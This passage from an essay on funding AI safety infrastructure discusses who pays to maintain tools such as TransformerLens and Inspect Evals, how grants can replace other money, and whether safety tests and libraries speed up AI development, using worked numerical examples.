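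## Who pays for upkeep and who else benefits

A software library is a public good, which causes two problems for a funder. Users have little reason to pay for its upkeep, and some of them want to make AI more capable rather than safer.

Suppose a shared tool costs £300,000 a year to maintain and saves each of 100 research groups £10,000 worth of work a year (invented numbers). Together the groups gain £1 million, but none of them would spend £300,000 to save £10,000, and each can hope the others will pay. A very large user, such as a government institute that saves £400,000 a year, would do better to pay the whole bill than to go without, and everyone else would benefit. But it would pay for the upkeep it needs, which may not be what the other groups need.

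UK AISI plays roughly this role for Inspect, its evaluation harness. Its own staff depend on the software, and it was still releasing new versions in October 2026.

Any number of people can copy a library without leaving less for others, but each bug report or proposed change takes maintainers' time away from other requests. Upkeep therefore takes more work as a tool becomes popular. When Inspect Evals, the collection of ready-made tests, gained users and contributors in 2025, its maintainers had to spend more time reviewing contributions.

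### Who has paid for TransformerLens

The interpretability library TransformerLens has depended on short grants to one person. In August 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, a small charitable fund that mostly supports individuals, gave TransformerLens's maintainer, Bryce Meyer, a $50,000 stipend to build open-source interpretability tools. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues list the grant in their report on the fund's spending.

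In 2025 Meyer sought money again, on the Manifund page *TransformerLens Bridge Funding*. He asked for $10,000 for two months of his own work and $3,000 for a mentee. This $13,000 was for a new feature, the adapter system that became version 3.0. Anything above that was for ordinary support, and a total of $30,000 would have let him manage the library for the rest of the year.

Neel Nanda, who created TransformerLens, had suggested that Meyer apply, and he funded the two months as a Manifund regrantor. He declared a conflict of interest because several of his own projects would benefit. Such conflicts are hard to avoid, since the people who best understand a tool's value are usually its users. Another commenter on the page counted over 500 public code repositories that relied on the library, including some from Meta, Redwood Research and METR. The creator of ARENA, a training course for safety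 researchers, called the library invaluable to the course.

Meyer later reported that a test version was out and that full-time development had funding until the end of the year. In February 2026 he needed to step back, and Larson became the primary maintainer. Larson doesn't explain why Meyer stepped back or who pays for the work now, so the handover is not evidence that short grants drove Meyer away. But the project was lucky to have Larson, who had worked with Meyer in an earlier job, heard about the library from him, and started contributing only a few months before the handover.

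The LTFF's reasoning shows how a tool can lose support as its field grows. Zhang and colleagues report that the fund raised its bar for interpretability grants because other funders and employers had become interested, and because it wanted to encourage other agendas. That is sensible for research grants, but when an agenda attracts more researchers, its tools attract more users. The maintainers then need more money just when a funder has decided that the area is no longer neglected.

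### The Inspect Evals appeal

The best figures on underfunding come from Inspect Evals. Arcadia Impact, which then managed the collection under contract to UK AISI, had the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff in mid-2025. It asked for 3.0 but got 1.2. UK AISI had budget constraints, and a new requirement to deduct 20% for value-added tax reduced what the contract could buy. The team expected £53,000 for September to November and had to look elsewhere for the rest.

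Arcadia Impact aimed to respond to proposed changes and bug reports within three days, and to follow up on changes within 24 hours. From past data, it estimated that meeting these targets more than 80% of the time would take at least 68 hours of engineering, presumably per week given the hours its engineers worked, but it expected to have fewer than 45. The estimate left out urgent requests, growth in demand and any work to find faults before users did.

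It asked for $50,000 to cover the three months and got it. Nanda supplied the last $20,000. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, gave $10,000 from his regranting budget and wrote that a large funder should be providing hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. Nanda agreed that a larger funder should take over. Five UK AISI staff had written testimonials for the appeal, but people who like a tool don't necessarily control their employer's budget.

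With the $50,000, the three-month budget came to £90,000. At that rate, the equivalent of three full-time staff would cost £360,000 a year, or about $490,000 at the appeal's exchange rate. That is about 0.03% of the roughly $1.8 billion that AI safety funders might give in 2026, based on estimates in the *AI safety funder bulletin*. The bulletin also reports that Manifund made 234 grants in 2025 worth about $6 million, an average of around $26,000 each. Manifund's regrantors can fill a three-month gap quickly, but they would struggle to pay for a team every year.

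In May 2026 Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new tests, so authors now have to keep the code themselves and list their tests on the public register. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains that maintaining quality and compatibility in a single package was "not sustainable" as the collection grew beyond 120 evaluations. Tests need fixed versions of other software to give the same results over time, but different tests need different versions, which conflict when installed together. Careful checking makes tests more reliable but also discourages people from contributing them.

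More money would have paid for more checking, but it wouldn't have removed the conflicts between versions. Helm, an unrelated software project, had moved from one central collection to a register for similar reasons. Inspect Evals' move to a register is therefore weak evidence that underfunding damaged it.

The register moves much of the cost of upkeep to the tests' authors. Arcadia Impact had complained that authors had too little incentive to check their code thoroughly or adapt it for high-stakes uses, such as testing a model before release, and they have no more incentive now. A funder that relies on a few registered tests may get better value from paying their authors than from supporting the register.

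### New tools or upkeep

Funders outside AI safety also prefer new, well-defined technical work with milestones to long-term care of existing software. OpenRefine is a free program for cleaning messy data, and its *2026 Funding Update and Budget Direction* (2026) says the project is increasingly unlikely to find the $140,000 to $160,000 a year that a general-purpose developer costs. OpenRefine's last grant ended in December 2025, and its developer's contract ended two months later. Meyer's $10,000 for two months would come to $60,000 a year, less than half of what OpenRefine budgeted for a developer.

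One reason for the preference is that the benefits of upkeep are hard to see. The LTFF had this problem when evaluating a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains about 15 websites and other services for the safety community. One fund manager strongly supported the grant, but two others who looked closely doubted that it met the fund's standard. Oliver Habryka, another manager, was not especially keen on any single service, but he backed the grant mainly because he had heard of many people benefiting and thought good infrastructure work often has benefits that are widely spread and hard to document.

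The managers voted to approve the grant. They generally lean towards a grant when one of them is very excited and the rest are neutral, since strong individual excitement may be a better sign of a great success than mild agreement. This rule worked here because the grant had a champion, but it would work less well for a library that everyone finds moderately useful.

The LTFF is closing, and EA Funds is replacing it with the Transformative AI Fund, which will favour fast, early-stage grants and tolerate failure. This suits people starting a tool more than people maintaining one. Even contributors to a well-known project can have to raise money a month at a time. In Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to Inspect*, one contributor asks for another $10,000 for the next month while seeking long-term funding. Another organisation, Meridian Labs, had already based parts of its software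 on this person's work.

A simple calculation can help a funder compare the two kinds of spending. Suppose a library saves each of 200 users five hours a month, or 1,000 hours in total, and that without a maintainer it loses 5% of its usefulness every month as new models appear. Over the first year, the hours lost are

1,000 × Σ (1 − 0.95ᵗ), for t = 1 to 12, ≈ 3,270.

A full-time maintainer works about 1,800 hours a year, so upkeep saves nearly twice as much time as it takes. With fewer than about 110 users, upkeep would take more time than it saved that year, and the funder might do better to stop paying for it.

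Now suppose the same person spends six months building a new tool and six months supporting it, with a one-in-four chance of attracting 200 similar users. The expected saving in the first year is 0.25 × 6 × 1,000 = 1,500 hours. A new tool is worth more than this estimate suggests if it makes possible research that people couldn't otherwise do, but it also needs upkeep once it has users.

An online survey in 2026 asked researchers which tools they lack. It was due to close on 1 September, with answers sorted by field to follow. Those answers could show which agendas existing tools serve badly, but they would be a poor guide to value for money, because people asking for free tools have no reason to consider the cost. Larson also planned a survey for TransformerLens, though a survey of a tool's users can easily miss people who stopped using it or never needed it.

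### When a grant replaces other money

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British and American governments supply so much free infrastructure that the claim that it is neglected needs qualification. Small charitable funders could not have paid for anything on the scale of Gemma Scope.

Suppliers release what suits them, though, and Google DeepMind trains components for its own Gemma models. Somebody else has to make the releases work with other models and with each other. Neuronpedia, an interpretability platform that Google DeepMind and Anthropic both use, does much of this work. Its first funding, according to Manifund, was a $2,500 grant from Manifund's regrantors in July 2023. Later donors included the LTFF and an OpenAI grant program. Neuronpedia also invites donations from the public. Its donation page, *Decode*, names one donor, David Chanin, who has co-written some of the platform's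 announcements.

Research grants also produce infrastructure, sometimes unintentionally, so a funder that supports only people may still be paying for some tools. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2023* (2023) grant report includes $50,000 for Joseph Bloom to study one kind of neural network. The manager who evaluated the grant saw him as a promising independent researcher. A few months later Bloom got another $25,000 through Manifund, which he used to release SAELens, the library for training sparse autoencoders. The same report lists $79,120 for Jay Bailey to work on machine learning for AI safety in 2022, and he later became technical lead of Inspect Evals.

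So upkeep and connecting tools to each other are the most neglected, and a grant for these is more likely to add something than one for a tool a company is about to release anyway. Such a grant may still replace money from someone else. The LTFF's managers faced this problem when they funded a workshop run by the AI company Conjecture. An organisation with flexible money can ask donors to pay for its most attractive project, then spend what it has saved on something less valuable. Partly for this reason, one manager treated the grant as about a quarter as cost-effective as it would otherwise have been, and warned that the discount was not very reliable.

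How much replacement matters depends on who saves money and what they do with it. Suppose a funder gives $100,000 for upkeep and there's a 60% chance that somebody else would have paid. If the other payer is a government institute that will spend its savings on safety work half as valuable, the grant is worth

0.4 × 100,000 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 100,000 = $70,000.

If the other payer is a company that will spend what it saves on ordinary products, the grant is worth only $40,000. A grant is less likely to replace other funding when the recipient has just one project and no reserves, as with a lone maintainer.

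UK AISI had already reduced the capacity it paid for when Manifund's regrantors stepped in, so the regrantors probably funded work that would not otherwise have happened that autumn. A promise to fill every future gap would be riskier, because UK AISI might then reasonably spend its limited budget on something nobody else would fund. A matching offer reduces this risk, because users of the tool who paid less would also lose matching money. Open Philanthropy once gave the LTFF $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to a limit that the fund reached. A funder could do the same for a shared tool, counting contributions from the institutes and companies that use it.

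### How safety tools can speed up AI development

Shared safety tools could help developers of more powerful AI by giving them tests to train towards, showing them how to design better models, or making their engineering easier.

The best-known study of safety tests and general ability is *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, several of them at the Center for AI Safety. They collected many models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted average that captured as much of the variation between models as possible. They treated this average as each model's general capability. They then measured whether more capable models also ranked higher on tests of safety, using Spearman's correlation:

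ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models have capability ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and safety ranks 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, then Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. That is nearly the same order, so the safety test tells people little that they couldn't have learned from a general test.

Many safety tests followed general capability closely, including TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. A company could therefore present ordinary progress as progress in safety, which is what the title refers to. Other tests did not follow capability. For example, more capable models tended to score higher on WMDP, which tests knowledge useful for building weapons and on which a safer model should score lower.

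The correlations suggest that a developer who tries to raise a model's TruthfulQA score may do so by building a generally better model, but that this wouldn't lower its WMDP score. They don't show that safety tests make models more capable, since a better model may simply do better on most tests. The WMDP questions cost a Manifund regrantor $190,000 in January 2024, mostly for consultants, and researchers now commonly use them to test methods for removing dangerous knowledge.

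Funders could ask grantees to report this correlation for any new safety test. This would take little extra work because, according to Allaire, Inspect Evals already includes most of the general tests that leading developers report. A high correlation is not always a reason to reject a test, since scores on a test of hacking ability should rise with capability if the test works.

Jay Bailey of Inspect Evals suggests that researchers apply a different check before publishing a test, by asking whether they would mind if AI companies trained on it. They might welcome this for a test of moral reasoning under uncertainty but not for one of advanced mathematics, where they would have to weigh the information gained against the help given to developers. The question matters even if no company intends to train on the test, because parts of it can end up in the training data anyway, as happened with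 SWE-bench Verified.

Modern agent tests may help developers more than lists of questions do. A coding task with a sandbox and an automatic scorer contains most of what a company needs for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success on practice tasks. The tools can also help developers improve "agent scaffolding", the code that lets a model plan and use tools. Arcadia Impact listed measuring how much better a model performs with improved scaffolding as one use of Inspect Evals. Evaluators measure this to find out what a model could do for a skilled user, and a company can do it to improve a product.

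At least one interpretability finding has clearly influenced model design. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a transformer that look for an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that the word that followed it will come next. Later that year, Fu, Dao and colleagues used an exercise based on induction heads to identify what an alternative to the transformer couldn't do, and designed a component called H3 that could. They might have found the weakness with another exercise, so the finding may have saved them only a little time. Shared infrastructure wasn't responsible for this influence, because Anthropic made the discovery with its own tools.

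The same worry arose at the LTFF over a $40,000 grant it made to help two researchers turn their work on steering language models into academic papers. Zhang and colleagues feared that better control over models would make the models more commercially attractive and so speed up AI development. They noted that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's preferences, raises the same concern. Zhang guessed that the grant was right, but said the fund's managers often found such decisions difficult.

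### How much the help to developers matters

Leading developers have a lot of their own software. Anthropic has Garçon for studying activations and Google DeepMind has Mishax, so losing TransformerLens would hardly slow them down. This argument is weaker for smaller companies and academic groups, which are more likely to rely on free software, and weaker still for a new test, because even a large company may have nothing like it.

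Funders may also want developers to use these tools, because a safety method protects the public only if someone builds it into a product. A developer that used shared tests to make its model more honest, or shared code to monitor the model's activations, would be doing what the funder hoped for. A licence that kept companies out would prevent this, and the experience with DuPont's mice suggests it could deter other researchers too.

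A funder can compare the two effects by thinking about time. Suppose safety researchers have T days before very powerful AI arrives, and a tool makes the whole safety field faster by a share s. If it also makes AI development faster by a share c, the amount of safety work that researchers finish in time is

W = T × (1 + s) / (1 + c).

The tool increases W only if s is greater than c. If T is 1,000 days, s is 5% and c is 0.1%, researchers complete work that would have taken about 1,049 days at the old speed. They gain 50 days from the tool and lose about one because AI arrives sooner. The AI industry's much larger size doesn't change the comparison by itself. If anything, it makes c smaller because a free library is a tiny part of what large companies use.

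But s is the effect on the whole field, so for one library it may be well below 1%, and c then has to be even smaller. The formula also leaves out harms from a shorter wait. Better software for safety researchers doesn't help governments write laws faster, and some safety research can't begin until more advanced models exist. A funder that worries about these harms should require s to be well above c.

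By this standard, the riskiest infrastructure is probably a large set of new, realistic tasks with automatic scoring, especially in programming or AI research. Developers want such tasks and can train on them directly. An evaluation harness has many uses outside safety, but developers can easily write or buy another, so it probably doesn't speed them up much. Activation libraries and sparse autoencoders have fewer commercial uses, and most published autoencoders fit only particular open-weight models. An occasional interpretability discovery could matter more than the tools behind it, but nobody can predict which one.

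Access and computing are easier to control. API credits for a company's own model give that company little new except the results. A cluster could be very useful to people building stronger models, but its owner can refuse them, as the Center for AI Safety does. The builders of a dangerous set of tasks can similarly keep the tasks private and run them for developers on request. Outsiders then couldn't check the tasks for mistakes, and every developer would depend on the same small team to find them.
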